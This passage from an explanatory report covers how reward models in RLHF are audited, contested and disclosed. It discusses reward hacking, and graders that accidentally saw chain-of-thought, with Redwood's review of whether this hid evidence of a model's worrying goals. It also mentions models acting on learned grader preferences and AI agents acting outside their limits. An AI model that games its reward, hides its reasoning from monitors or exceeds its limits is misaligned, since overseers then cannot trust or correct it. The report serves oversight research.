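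Suppose three reward models score an ordinary answer 1.0, 0.9 and 1.1, and a string of gibberish 4.0, −0.5 and 0.4. The gibberish has the higher average, 1.3 against 1.0. The ordinary answer scores higher if the developer uses the lowest of the three scores instead, 0.9 against −0.5. It also scores higher if the developer subtracts half the variance from each average, which lowers the gibberish to about −0.6 and barely changes the ordinary answer's score.

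An ensemble makes revision easier because the developer can replace one faulty member and keep the others, and because disagreement between members shows where new comparisons would be most useful. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), experiments show that cautious scoring can greatly reduce overoptimisation, especially when the labels are noisy.

The main objection to reward model ensembles is that their members often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when the members came from separate pretraining runs than when they differed only in fine-tuning. That is consistent with the later finding that reward models inherit values from their base models. But even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some kinds of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors.

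Ensembles also multiply the compute needed for scoring. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists versions that need less compute, in which the members share most of their parameters or the developer averages their weights into one model. Sharing parameters probably makes the members more likely to make the same errors, and averaging the weights leaves no separate members to compare or replace.

#### Continual reward learning

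Leike and colleagues proposed training the reward model and the policy at the same time, with the user giving feedback throughout. If, for example, the policy starts to write pages of warnings, people can compare some of those responses with plain answers, and the reward model learns from the comparisons before the behavior is well established. The reward model scores the policy's responses, so people need to judge only a sample of them.

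Revising the reward model during training can correct faults that nobody had found when a single repair would have been made. Baldo and colleagues' results support this approach, although Dynalize uses a language model's penalties instead of new human comparisons. However, the labelling never finishes, and people must be able to recognise each new fault. A changing reward is also harder to audit. The final policy may have learned a habit from scores that the reward model gave weeks earlier and no longer gives, so an investigator would need a saved copy of every version of the reward model and a record of when the policy trained on it.

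## Contesting a reward: who may complain, on what grounds and to whom

Every revision described so far began with a decision by the developer. OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o because it agreed with the complaints, but it could have decided otherwise. If people could contest a reward, the developer would at least have to consider their objection and give reasons if it refused.

A contest needs five things. The first is a claimant with standing, meaning a person or group that the rules allow to complain. The second is a ground, meaning a stated reason that somebody can check, such as a failure to meet one of the five standards for rewards. The other three are a forum to hear the complaint, a duty to answer it with reasons, and a remedy, which here means a change to the reward model, a signal or the reward mix.

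### Borrowing from disputes about decisions

Most writing on contesting AI concerns decisions about one person, such as a refused loan. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to contest such decisions, modelled on the legal idea of due process. As *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) summarises their scheme, lawmakers face two choices. They can spell out the procedure in advance, or declare a right and leave the details to others. They can also specify the grounds for a complaint, or provide only a process. Applied to rewards, the choices might give these four rules (the wording is invented):

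| | Procedure fixed in advance | Procedure left open |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds specified | The developer must answer within 30 days any complaint that a reward disadvantages a dialect | Users may challenge a reward that disadvantages their dialect |
| Grounds left open | The developer must answer any complaint about a reward within 30 days | Users may challenge a reward |

The easiest rule for a developer to accept is one that lets the developer decide what counts as a valid complaint and how long to take to deal with it.

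Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, studied 65 submissions to the Australian government about a proposed set of AI ethics principles. The submissions raised four questions that any scheme has to settle: what people can contest, who can do so, who is accountable, and what kind of review follows. Most described something like an appeal against an official's decision, in which a person learns of the decision, gets an explanation, asks for a review and receives a new decision.

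Rewards fit this sequence badly. A reward model does its scoring during training, before the user has asked anything, so there is no particular decision to notify anyone about. Some of the submissions did go further. They wanted people to be able to challenge an algorithm's design, training data and decision rules, and they wanted groups to be able to sue together. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested letting people complain about algorithms that might affect them in future. (The submissions came mostly from academics and companies, so they are poor evidence of what affected people want.)

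Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, reviewed the research on contestable systems and concluded that people should be able to intervene throughout a system's life, including while developers are still designing it. For rewards, intervening during design works better than waiting until the system is in use, because developers make the choices people might object to, such as who labels the answers and how much each signal counts, before users see any answers. They also draw on earlier work that distinguishes contesting from voicing an opinion, because contesting requires information to base arguments on and someone in charge who has to engage with those arguments.

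Lack of information is a common obstacle. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) coded 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions. Among the resolved cases, claimants who had at least some evidence about how the system behaved succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who had none succeeded in 1 of 11. Stewart warns that this difference probably reflects which cases reach court and does not claim that access caused the successes. The coding may also exaggerate the gap, because Stewart recorded borderline cases as partial access if the claimants could make specific, testable claims and as no access if their claims stayed general. People with specific claims are more likely to win anyway.

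Evidence also did not help claimants who had no legal remedy. In six disputes with online platforms, the claimants had full access but lost every time because US law shields platforms from liability.

### What a thumbs-down, a bug report and an audit lack

Any user can complain about an answer by clicking thumbs-down, but the click doesn't record a reason, and nobody is obliged to reply. The complaint may eventually change a reward, though not necessarily in the direction the user wanted. If one user rejects an answer because it flatters them, and a thousand others approve of similar answers, a signal trained on all these clicks will favour flattery.

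A bug report goes to people who can fix things, but its ground is that the system departs from what the developer intended. If the developer meant the reward to favour cautious answers, a report that the chatbot is too cautious is a disagreement with that choice, and the developer can close it as intended behaviour. The people who read the report may also have no authority over training.

An audit can supply the best evidence of the three, but no one has to act on it. OpenAI, for example, was free to overrule the expert testers who had doubts about its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

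### A dialect that scores lower

African American Language (AAL) is a variety of English spoken by Black people in the United States and Canada, with its own grammar and pronunciation. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared how 17 reward models score AAL and White Mainstream English, their term for what others call Standard American English.

The researchers removed the items that involved code from RewardBench, which left 1,843. They then used published rules to rewrite each prompt and both answers in African American Language (AAL). Some rules change the grammar, for instance by dropping "is", and others change spellings to match pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier studies.

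All 17 reward models were less accurate on the rewritten items. Average accuracy was about 78% on the originals and fell by 4 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1 to 7 points across models. The drop was statistically significant for 12 models. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly preferred the answer that refused. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" and the answers were rewritten too, the same model preferred an answer that supplied a PIN.

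Mire and colleagues also kept the AAL prompt fixed and compared the scores for the AAL and mainstream English versions of each answer. All 17 models tended to score the mainstream version higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. This comparison is the most relevant to training, which depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. A policy trained on such scores would learn to answer AAL speakers in mainstream English.

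The results were less clear for text that people had written. On 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets and their translations, six models significantly favoured mainstream English, nine favoured AAL and two showed no clear preference. These texts had no prompts, so they were unlike the reward models' usual input. For the rewritten items, reviewers had given the pronunciation rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness, so the reward models may have penalised odd text as well as dialect. A better test would use prompts and answers written by AAL speakers.

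Mire and colleagues did not train a policy on any of these reward models, so their results do not show that AAL speakers receive worse answers from a chatbot.

### Where the speakers' complaint stops

Suppose a tenants' association has many members who write in African American Language (AAL), and suspects that a popular chatbot gives them worse advice about eviction notices. The association has read the study and wants the developer to correct the reward.

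The complaint needs to come from a group, because one tenant could hardly detect the problem. If 78% of answers were good in one dialect and 74% in the other, comparing separate samples would take about 1,800 answers in each dialect for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% threshold. The association could collect that many, but a feedback button accepts one user's view of one answer. Courts are not designed for such complaints either, since their remedies generally concern individuals, as an article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* argues for recognising a group right to contest AI systems.

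The association must then choose its grounds for complaint. It could object that the reward model picks the worse answer more often when the text is in AAL. This is a strong ground if rewriting the text in AAL did not change which answer was better, as Mire and colleagues assume. It could also object that the reward model scores replies in mainstream English higher, but some of its members may not agree that this is a fault. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

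The association will also have difficulty getting evidence. The study tested public reward models, and the developer can reply that its own is different. The association can compare the chatbot's answers in both dialects, but a gap could come from the starting model, another signal or the policy's own generalisation rather than the reward model. Only the developer can produce the reward model scores that would settle the matter. One solution is to shift the burden of proof. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* mentions an argument that the operator of a system should have to show that the system's decisions are fair.

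For a closed product, the association lacks the evidence to support its complaint. Even if an employee leaked the test results, the association would have nowhere to take the complaint, because no large developer appears to have a published procedure for complaints about a reward. It could write to customer support, but those staff do not control training, and the developer could ignore the letter unless it had a legal duty to respond. The developer could collect comparisons in AAL and retrain the reward model on them, so the obstacle is not technical.

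The association can do more with an open reward model, because it can download the model, repeat the test and publish the results. But the maintainers don't have to reply. Even if they release a corrected version, other developers may already have trained policies on the old one, and the maintainers cannot change those.

### The argument for contestable rewards

The case for giving the association a hearing can be set out in four premises:

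1. Rewards settle questions on which reasonable people differ.
2. They affect people who had no say in them.
3. Complaints about single answers cannot change them.
4. Developers owe people in this position a means of dispute.

#### Do rewards settle contested questions?

Many reward signals, such as whether a program passes its tests, don't need a complaints process. A developer might add that the remaining choices are house style, which a company may decide for itself, as a newspaper does.

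But rewards also influence what a chatbot says about abortion, when it refuses a request and whether it tells a grieving person what they want to hear. RLHF does not determine the right answer in these cases. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) quotes an early claim by Leike and colleagues that the approach is agnostic about ethical outlook, and concludes that whoever builds the application has to specify the ethics. Training can also turn a narrow majority into an almost universal answer, as the 60/40 example showed. The premise holds for these reward signals, and a right to contest could be limited to them.

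#### Did the people affected have no say?

Users can switch to another chatbot, which gives them some influence. This works well for matters of taste. If one company's model is too chatty, a rival can offer a terse one.

Switching works less well when the alternatives share the fault. All 17 reward models in the dialect study were less accurate on the rewritten AAL items, and Elle found that when social groups were ranked by how well a reward model matched their opinions, the rankings were similar across seven models. Some affected people are not users. If an employer uses a chatbot to summarise job applications, an applicant whose dialect it misreads cannot switch to another.

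It is harder to decide how much a reward must affect someone before they can complain. Many of the Australian submissions called for a right to contest decisions with a "significant" impact and asked who would define the term. A 4-point drop in a reward model's accuracy may or may not qualify, and nobody can tell how it affects a user without a trained policy to examine.

#### Can complaints about single answers change a reward?

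Individual complaints can expose systemic errors, so the third premise is false as stated. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* observes that a challenge to one government decision can do this. In the case of rewards, complaints about ChatGPT's tone started the search that eventually led OpenAI to the goblin signal.

A weaker premise still holds, namely that such complaints cannot oblige anyone to examine the reward. OpenAI chose to investigate the goblins, and that habit was conspicuous and embarrassing. A small difference in accuracy between dialects is neither conspicuous nor embarrassing. Each affected user sees a few disappointing answers with many possible causes, and no pattern appears unless someone collects those answers by dialect.

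#### Do developers owe people a means of dispute?

One objection is that a developer may replace a reward model within months, and a careful review could take as long. By the time the association won, the reward model it complained about might no longer be in use.

Developers reuse preference data, labelling instructions, written criteria and base models, so a fault in any of these can reappear in the next reward model. A complaint about a retired model should therefore identify whatever the developer intends to reuse rather than dispute the model's scores, and the remedy should apply to the next reward model.

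Another objection is that disclosure invites gaming. With enough access to the scores, the search methods described earlier can find bad answers that score highly. A detailed public description of a reward could also end up in the next policy's training data, since language models learn from published text. In experiments by Marks and colleagues and by Højmark and colleagues, models trained on documents about graders' preferences went on to act on those preferences.

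These are good reasons not to publish the reward model, but most complaints don't require publication. Stewart proposes letting affected people submit altered inputs and see whether the outcome changes, without revealing how the system works. Where the risks are high, he would restrict access to licensed representatives. The association could submit its questions and labelled answers in both dialects and receive two accuracy figures, which would be of little use to someone trying to game the reward. It would still have to trust that the developer had tested the reward it uses, or have someone independent confirm this.

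The third worry is capture. A political campaign or an industry lobby could file thousands of complaints, while people with less time and money file none. Several of the Australian submissions warned against relying on contestation alone because it leaves the work to the people harmed. Adobe added that internal reviews could burden small businesses.

Rules can limit capture of the forum that hears complaints. If the forum decides on evidence, ten thousand copies of a complaint count no more than one. The rules can also separate the right to complain from the power to decide, for example by having randomly chosen members of the public judge questions of value. Poorly resourced groups would still need help producing evidence. But the present arrangements aren't neutral either, since user ratings come only from users who choose to give them, and the developer decides how much those ratings count.

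These objections narrow the general right to dispute scores to a procedure in which groups could complain, on stated grounds, about the lasting parts of a reward that settles contested questions. The developer would have to respond with test results and reasons. The argument for this rests on fairness to the people affected. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure would produce better rewards.

### Contesting the written specification instead

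A rival proposal is to leave the reward to engineers and let the public dispute the written specification. Anyone can read a specification, unlike a table of scores, which few people could interpret. A specification also outlasts individual reward models and covers every signal at once. People who disagree about how a chatbot should discuss religion can argue over a paragraph on religion without learning what a reward model is.

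The weakness of contesting the specification is that the reward may not follow the text, as Buyl and colleagues found. The tenants' association might persuade a developer to promise equal service in every dialect, and the reward model would still make the same mistakes. Contesting the specification can settle what the rule should be, but nobody objects to the rule in this case. The association is complaining that the scores break it.

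#### Graders that read the rules

Written rules affect the reward more directly when they are used in the scoring. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model chooses which of two answers better fits a written principle, and a reward model learns from these choices. OpenAI's rule-based rewards, from 2024, use a grader to check short statements about an answer, such as whether a refusal is judgemental. A formula turns the results into points, which the developer adds to an ordinary reward model's score. In deliberative alignment, another OpenAI method from 2024, a grader is given the relevant safety rules when it scores answers.

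With such graders, an objector can point to a particular line and ask for its removal. But changing a line may still have little effect on the policy. Suppose a grader gives an answer 0.2 points for recommending a professional, and a learned reward model separately adds 0.15 points for the same advice. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives the advice half the time, the trained policy gives it 97% of the time. If a complaint succeeds and the developer deletes the line, a policy trained afresh still gives the advice 82% of the time, because the learned reward model has not changed.

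A grader also has to interpret its criteria, and one that is less accurate on AAL than on mainstream English may misapply a fair rule to AAL speakers. One can check whether an edit to the criteria has affected the reward by scoring the same pairs of answers under the old and new text, with all signals included, and counting how many pairs change order.

#### Three attempts at outside input

The clearest case of public input shaping a reward is Collective Constitutional AI, a 2023 experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 Americans used an online platform to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers removed duplicates, kept statements with broad support and reworded them as principles. About half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility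 for people with disabilities.

The researchers then trained one model with the public's principles and another with Anthropic's. Because the principles guided the choices the reward model learned from, the public's input affected the reward. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics tests, and the public's version showed less social bias on a standard benchmark.

Even so, the project consulted its participants but gave them no way to contest the reward. They made proposals rather than complaints about a particular fault, the researchers decided how to word the principles, and nobody could appeal. The models were research models, although Anthropic later said that it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3. It did not publish a comparison that isolated the principle's effect on the reward.

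In 2025, OpenAI sought public views on the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. More than 1,000 people from various countries ranked possible answers to contentious prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied, found broad agreement, and used the disagreements to propose edits, some of which it adopted. This comes closer to contestation, because participants gave reasons and OpenAI reported what it had done about them. But OpenAI chose the participants and the prompts, and it judged the proposals itself. It announced changes only to the text and did not show that any reward signal scored answers differently afterwards.

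In January 2026, Anthropic replaced its constitution's list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind them. Anthropic consulted outside experts and asked earlier versions of Claude for comments, but it did not hold a public vote. Anthropic says that Claude uses the document to create training data, including rankings of possible answers, so the text can influence what training rewards. But an outsider who persuaded Anthropic to change a sentence would have no public way to check whether any ranking changed as a result.

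### Reward Reports

A public record of changes would help with this. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023) propose a document that developers would keep updating while a system is in use. Its six parts cover basic details, the purpose of the optimisation, the system's relation to the people and institutions around it, the technical implementation, evaluation and maintenance. Among other things, developers would explain how they scaled and combined the terms of the reward, which kinds of reward hacking they know about, and what they measure but leave out of the reward, such as differences between demographic groups.

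One question concerns recourse: "Can stakeholders or users contest the decisions or actions of the system?" It covers the system's behavior but not the reward behind it, so a developer with a good appeals process for individual answers could say yes while accepting no complaints about the reward. The maintenance part goes further. There, developers state which events would lead them to revisit the report, and one suggested example is a defined group of stakeholders with the power to demand an audit. A tenants' association with that power would have standing and a way to obtain evidence. Developers also record each update and the reason for it in the report's changelog.

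Gilbert and colleagues corresponded with the designers of BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022, and then filled in an example for it. They wrote that users had no direct means of recourse beyond downvoting individual messages and giving feedback on them. Users could also raise problems on the project's GitHub page, where response times varied widely.

Users who downvoted a message from Meta's chatbot could choose a reason from a short menu, such as "off topic", "rude" or "nonsensical", or write their own. These reasons are something like grounds for a complaint, but they aren't reliable. When Meta showed crowdworkers a sample of the same conversations, the crowdworkers agreed with 79% of the users' dislikes but often disagreed about the reason. For the smaller version of the chatbot, crowdworkers were far more likely than users to call the disliked message off topic,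 while users more often called it rude.

BlenderBot also used a classifier to flag adversarial users and keep their feedback out of the training data. This offers some protection against capture, but wrongly excluded users had no stated way to object. Meta also did not document when it would retrain the model or how it would weigh users' feedback against paid labels.

For the dialect complaint, a useful changelog entry would give the accuracy gap before and after the correction and identify the first policy trained on the corrected reward. The association could then run its own tests on that policy. A Reward Report could include such an entry, but the proposal does not require developers to write one.

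## Outside access: independent review, disclosure and law

The tenants' association could count a chatbot's bad answers in two dialects, but only the developer had the scores that might explain them. An outsider's access can range from a chat window to the complete records of a training run. The table lists the main levels in rough order.

| Access | What an outsider can establish | What remains open |
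|---|---|---|
| Answers from the released policy | That the policy has a habit, and how common it is | Whether training rewarded the habit |
| Probabilities from the policy and its starting model | How much more likely training made an answer | Which part of training did so |
| Scores from the reward model | Whether this signal favours the habit | How much the signal counted in training |
| Weights of the reward model | Extreme scores that nobody thought to look for, and how the model represents an answer | Whether the scores come from the annotators or the base model |
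| Preference data and labelling instructions | Whether annotators favoured the habit, and whether the developer told them to | What the other signals rewarded |
| Reward mix and training logs | What the policy wrote in training, and the total reward for each answer | Whether the habit would have appeared anyway |
| Permission to rerun training | Whether the habit disappears without the signal | Whose preferences the reward should follow |

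Scores are the first direct evidence about a reward, and most of the audit methods described earlier need them. They can still mislead someone who doesn't know how training combined the different reward signals, since a signal with a low weight may have had little effect on the policy.

An outside evaluator also has to know that the reward model they are given is the one used to train the policy. To find out, they can pick a few hundred answers at random from the training logs, score them with the reward model and check whether the results match the logged scores.

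### Which reward models are open

Nvidia published Nemotron-4-340B-Reward in June 2024 and a 70-billion-parameter reward model that October. Bukharin and colleagues attacked both in their tests of Adv-RM. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released a reward model in November 2024 with its Tülu 3 language models, along with the preference data and training code. Christian and colleagues' 2025 statement that no major industry or nonprofit laboratory had openly released a reward model was therefore too strong.

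The reward models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini remain private. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined came from the company Skywork and from individual researchers or small groups.

Lambert and colleagues pointed out in their 2023 history of RLHF that secrecy shields a reward model from outside testing more than it shields a policy. Outsiders can attack a closed chatbot through its public interface and find weaknesses that the company missed, but they cannot do this with a private reward model, even though the developer may reuse it to train the next policy.

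### Graders that saw private reasoning

In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed a fault that no outsider could have found from the released models. Graders had access during training to the *chain of thought*, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers. Developers generally try to hide this text from graders. If it affects the score, training rewards reasoning that graders score highly, and the text becomes a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. Exposing it to a grader is therefore a fault in the reward, even if every score looks sensible.

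OpenAI built a system to detect this and ran it on past training runs. It found that some graders had seen the chains of thought of recent models during reinforcement learning. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, which assesses OpenAI's account, gives the share for one of them: the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking. (A trajectory is one complete attempt at a task.)

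Anthropic reported a larger case in a risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It said that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks were computer use through a graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases that code included preference models, which are reward models in the sense used here. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Redwood applies the 8% to all three models, but Anthropic gave that figure for Mythos Preview and no separate figures for the other two.

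Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning, but it thought some effect was plausible. To protect intellectual property, it also removed several passages from the public report, including one attached to the sentence that names the two other models.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* suggests that someone could have noticed the error by reading 100 random examples of exactly what the reward code received. A sample of that size would probably catch an error as frequent as Anthropic's, but would be much less likely to catch a rarer one.

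| Share of episodes affected | Chance that 100 random examples include at least one | Examples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The last row matters because an earlier, separate error in the training of Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, according to Redwood. Reading random examples would probably have missed it. Redwood proposes an automatic test for such errors that changes only the chain of thought in a logged trajectory, scores it again and checks whether the reward changes. This is the same idea as the controlled pairs that auditors use on reward models, applied to an input that should not affect the reward.

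Redwood estimates that the 8% error would have taken a few hours to notice and a couple of weeks of one person's time to prevent reliably. These figures are guesses, since Redwood calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic wild speculation. Noticing or preventing the error would require the training logs or the reward code, and Redwood had neither. In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own chains of thought out of training, but OpenAI's scan later showed that this praise was at least partly mistaken.

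### What Redwood accepted and what it could not check

OpenAI argued that the exposure had probably done little harm. It compared graders that could see the chain of thought with graders that could not, and found no easily measured effect on the rewards. A monitorability score, which measures how much a reader can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, though not of GPT-5.4 Thinking, and the score was again unaffected.

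OpenAI also reported experiments in which it deliberately let graders see the reasoning. These experiments did not change the properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured, and all but one exposed more samples to graders than the training of any affected released model had.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. It called the first two lines of evidence moderately strong, because they rule out a large effect, and it found the experiments compelling for the properties they covered. The reviewer wrote that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that the exposure alone would have caused. That figure is a personal judgement that nobody can recompute, but it shows how far the reviewer was persuaded.

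OpenAI's tests could still have missed small or rare effects. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with blind graders about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts agreed with each other. Redwood thinks two such blind graders might disagree 3% of the time. If so, the comparison could easily miss a 1% effect. If seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the affected grader's scores, and that grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories, the fault would have changed the reward for 1.5 trajectories in 10,000.

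How much training that represents depends on the size of the run. Redwood guessed ten trillion tokens, in which case the faulty scores would have affected about 1.5 billion. In a run that large, even a tiny share could exceed the amount of reinforcement learning in nearly all published research on the subject. OpenAI knows the real figure but withheld it as commercially sensitive. Redwood called it the most important fact missing from OpenAI's post.

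An average can also hide a change in something rare. Redwood's example is a model that mentions a worrying goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and gets a lower reward only there. That would be 1.5 in 100,000 trajectories overall (Redwood's review says 1.5 in 10,000, apparently a slip). The monitorability score might not change even though training had removed evidence that researchers would have wanted. OpenAI staff told Redwood they thought this scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood put the chance that the exposure had suppressed evidence of this general kind at about 3%.

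How convincing the post is therefore depends largely on how a reader treats the claims OpenAI makes without evidence. Redwood found OpenAI's conclusion very reasonable if those claims are all correct. The case is somewhat weaker if a reader ignores them. Redwood says the post is "absolutely not convincing" if a reader assumes that OpenAI selected what to report in order to reassure people.

The review did improve the public record. Redwood complained in its first draft that crucial information was missing, and OpenAI then added answers to the most important questions. Redwood also said it would help to know the average difference between rewards from graders that saw the reasoning and rewards from graders that didn't, divided by the normal spread of rewards in training. OpenAI could publish that ratio without revealing how large the run was.

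But Redwood reviewed a document that OpenAI chose to show it. It did not have the logs, the graders or the models at each stage of training, so it could judge whether the conclusions followed from the reported results but not whether the results were right. Redwood also says in the review that it would like more work of this kind from AI companies, which gives it a mild reason to stay on good terms with them.

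### What developers disclose

In their 2023 survey of RLHF's problems, well before these incidents, Casper and colleagues had asked developers to disclose details of every stage. For the human feedback, they wanted to know how the developer chose and trained its evaluators, how it picked the examples, what type of feedback it collected and how consistent that feedback was. For the reward model, they asked for the loss function, the treatment of disagreement between annotators, and test results, including those from attempts to break the model. They also wanted tests of the policy, reports of audits, and plans for correcting failures after release. Where publishing these details would reveal too much about how to build a model, they suggested disclosing them privately to auditors.

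Lambert and colleagues wrote their list as questions, several about influences that a developer may never have examined. They asked, for example, whether professional labellers follow the instructions or their own values, whether judging hundreds of answers in a row changes what labellers prefer, and whether a comparison about healthcare should count the same as one about food. They also asked developers to publish learning curves, which show how the reward changes during training. With those and a separate measure of quality, a reader could see whether training had continued after the policy stopped improving.

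Developers now publish a good deal about the policy but very little about the reward. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best overall measure of disclosure, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A middle group of Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36.

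The fall from 58 is partly due to changes in the test. Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators for 2025 and added companies they had not scored before. Six of the 13 companies did not submit a report, so the researchers collected the information themselves. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

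Companies tended to disclose tests of their models' capabilities and risks, which partly meets the request for policy evaluations, but they often gave too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. Training data was among the subjects they revealed least about. The index does cover what instructions a company gives the people who produce its data, how it pays them and where they are.

None of the 100 indicators is specifically about the reward model. The closest one is met if the developer clearly describes the learning objective of each training stage or, failing that, how the stage changes the model. A company could presumably pass by stating that it used reinforcement learning to make answers more helpful, without disclosing its reward signals, their weights or their known faults.

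The passage on training in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking explains that reinforcement learning teaches the model to refine its thinking, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes, but it doesn't name a reward signal. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, by contrast, reported the number of prompts used to train the reward model and how often the labellers agreed.

Developers have done more to meet two requests from 2023. Lambert and colleagues wanted users to see which preferences a developer intended its model to have, and OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution now show much of this. Developers also sometimes publish detailed accounts of faults they have found, as OpenAI did with sycophancy and the goblins. These accounts reveal more about rewards than the routine documents do, but each company decides which faults to write up. Reward Reports would make such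 accounts routine, but no law requires them.

### What the law can reach

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring developers to disclose a reward model. Under Article 53, developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation that covers training and testing. They must give it to the AI Office (the European Commission's AI regulator) or to national authorities on request, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Some open-source models are exempt.

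Annex XI of the Act requires the documentation to cover the training methods, the reasons for the key design choices, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A policy trained with RLHF optimises a reward, so an honest answer must describe the reward in some form. It is less clear how much detail is required. The phrase is hard to read as requiring the reward model itself, and a developer might try to satisfy it with a sentence about helpfulness and safety. A regulator that wanted the weights in the reward mix could argue that they are key design choices.

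The European Commission (2025) has also published a voluntary code of practice. Its signatories promise to keep this documentation up to date and to give relevant information to companies that build products on the model. If a developer replaces a reward signal, the documentation should in principle change too.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the developer to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For an evaluation, it can request access to the general-purpose model through an API or other technical means, including source code. That wording refers to the model the developer supplies, so a developer could argue that it excludes a separate reward model.

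The tenants' association can't use any of these powers itself. Companies that build on a model may file a formal complaint, and a panel of scientific experts can alert the Commission to a serious risk. The association could write to the AI Office, but the documentation duty gives it no right to see the file. If officials looked into the reward, the Act would require them to protect trade secrets, and the association might never learn what they found.

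Under Article 86, when a company or public body bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, anyone significantly affected has the right to ask it to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This might help the job applicant whose dialect a chatbot misreads. But the explanation comes from the employer, and an employer that bought access to a chatbot has never seen the reward model and can't explain it.

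California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A reward model that marks down a dialect falls far below that threshold. A faulty reward model would matter under this law only if it contributed to a catastrophic risk, and even then the law doesn't require developers to disclose its details. Developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish if they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, although the law also protects employees who report certain dangers.

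New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, likewise deals with severe harms and leaves enforcement to state officials. Neither state's law gives users a way to complain about a reward.

Lawsuits may become another route to outside access. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over incidents in which its AI agents had acted outside their limits. Attorney General Rob Bonta counted 80 such incidents, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Each side in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other, and those could include documents about the training rewards if the case depends on why the agents behaved as they did. But a court can keep such documents from the public.

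### Evaluators inside the companies

The most extensive access now on offer is voluntary. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. These *embedded evaluators* would have roughly the same access as employees, so they might be able to see the reward mix and the training logs.

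The companies and the evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve full reports. One person with knowledge of earlier reviews told Reuters that the problem is hard to avoid because what a company regards as its most valuable secrets can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. The reward mix is a good example, since it is both part of the recipe for a model and a likely source of its faults.

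Anthropic named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first evaluator and said it would pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the lab they assess.

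Anthropic later gave broader access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, they received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports. It can ask for removals only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. These terms might allow METR to publish findings about a reward mix, since that is not obviously a detail of architecture.

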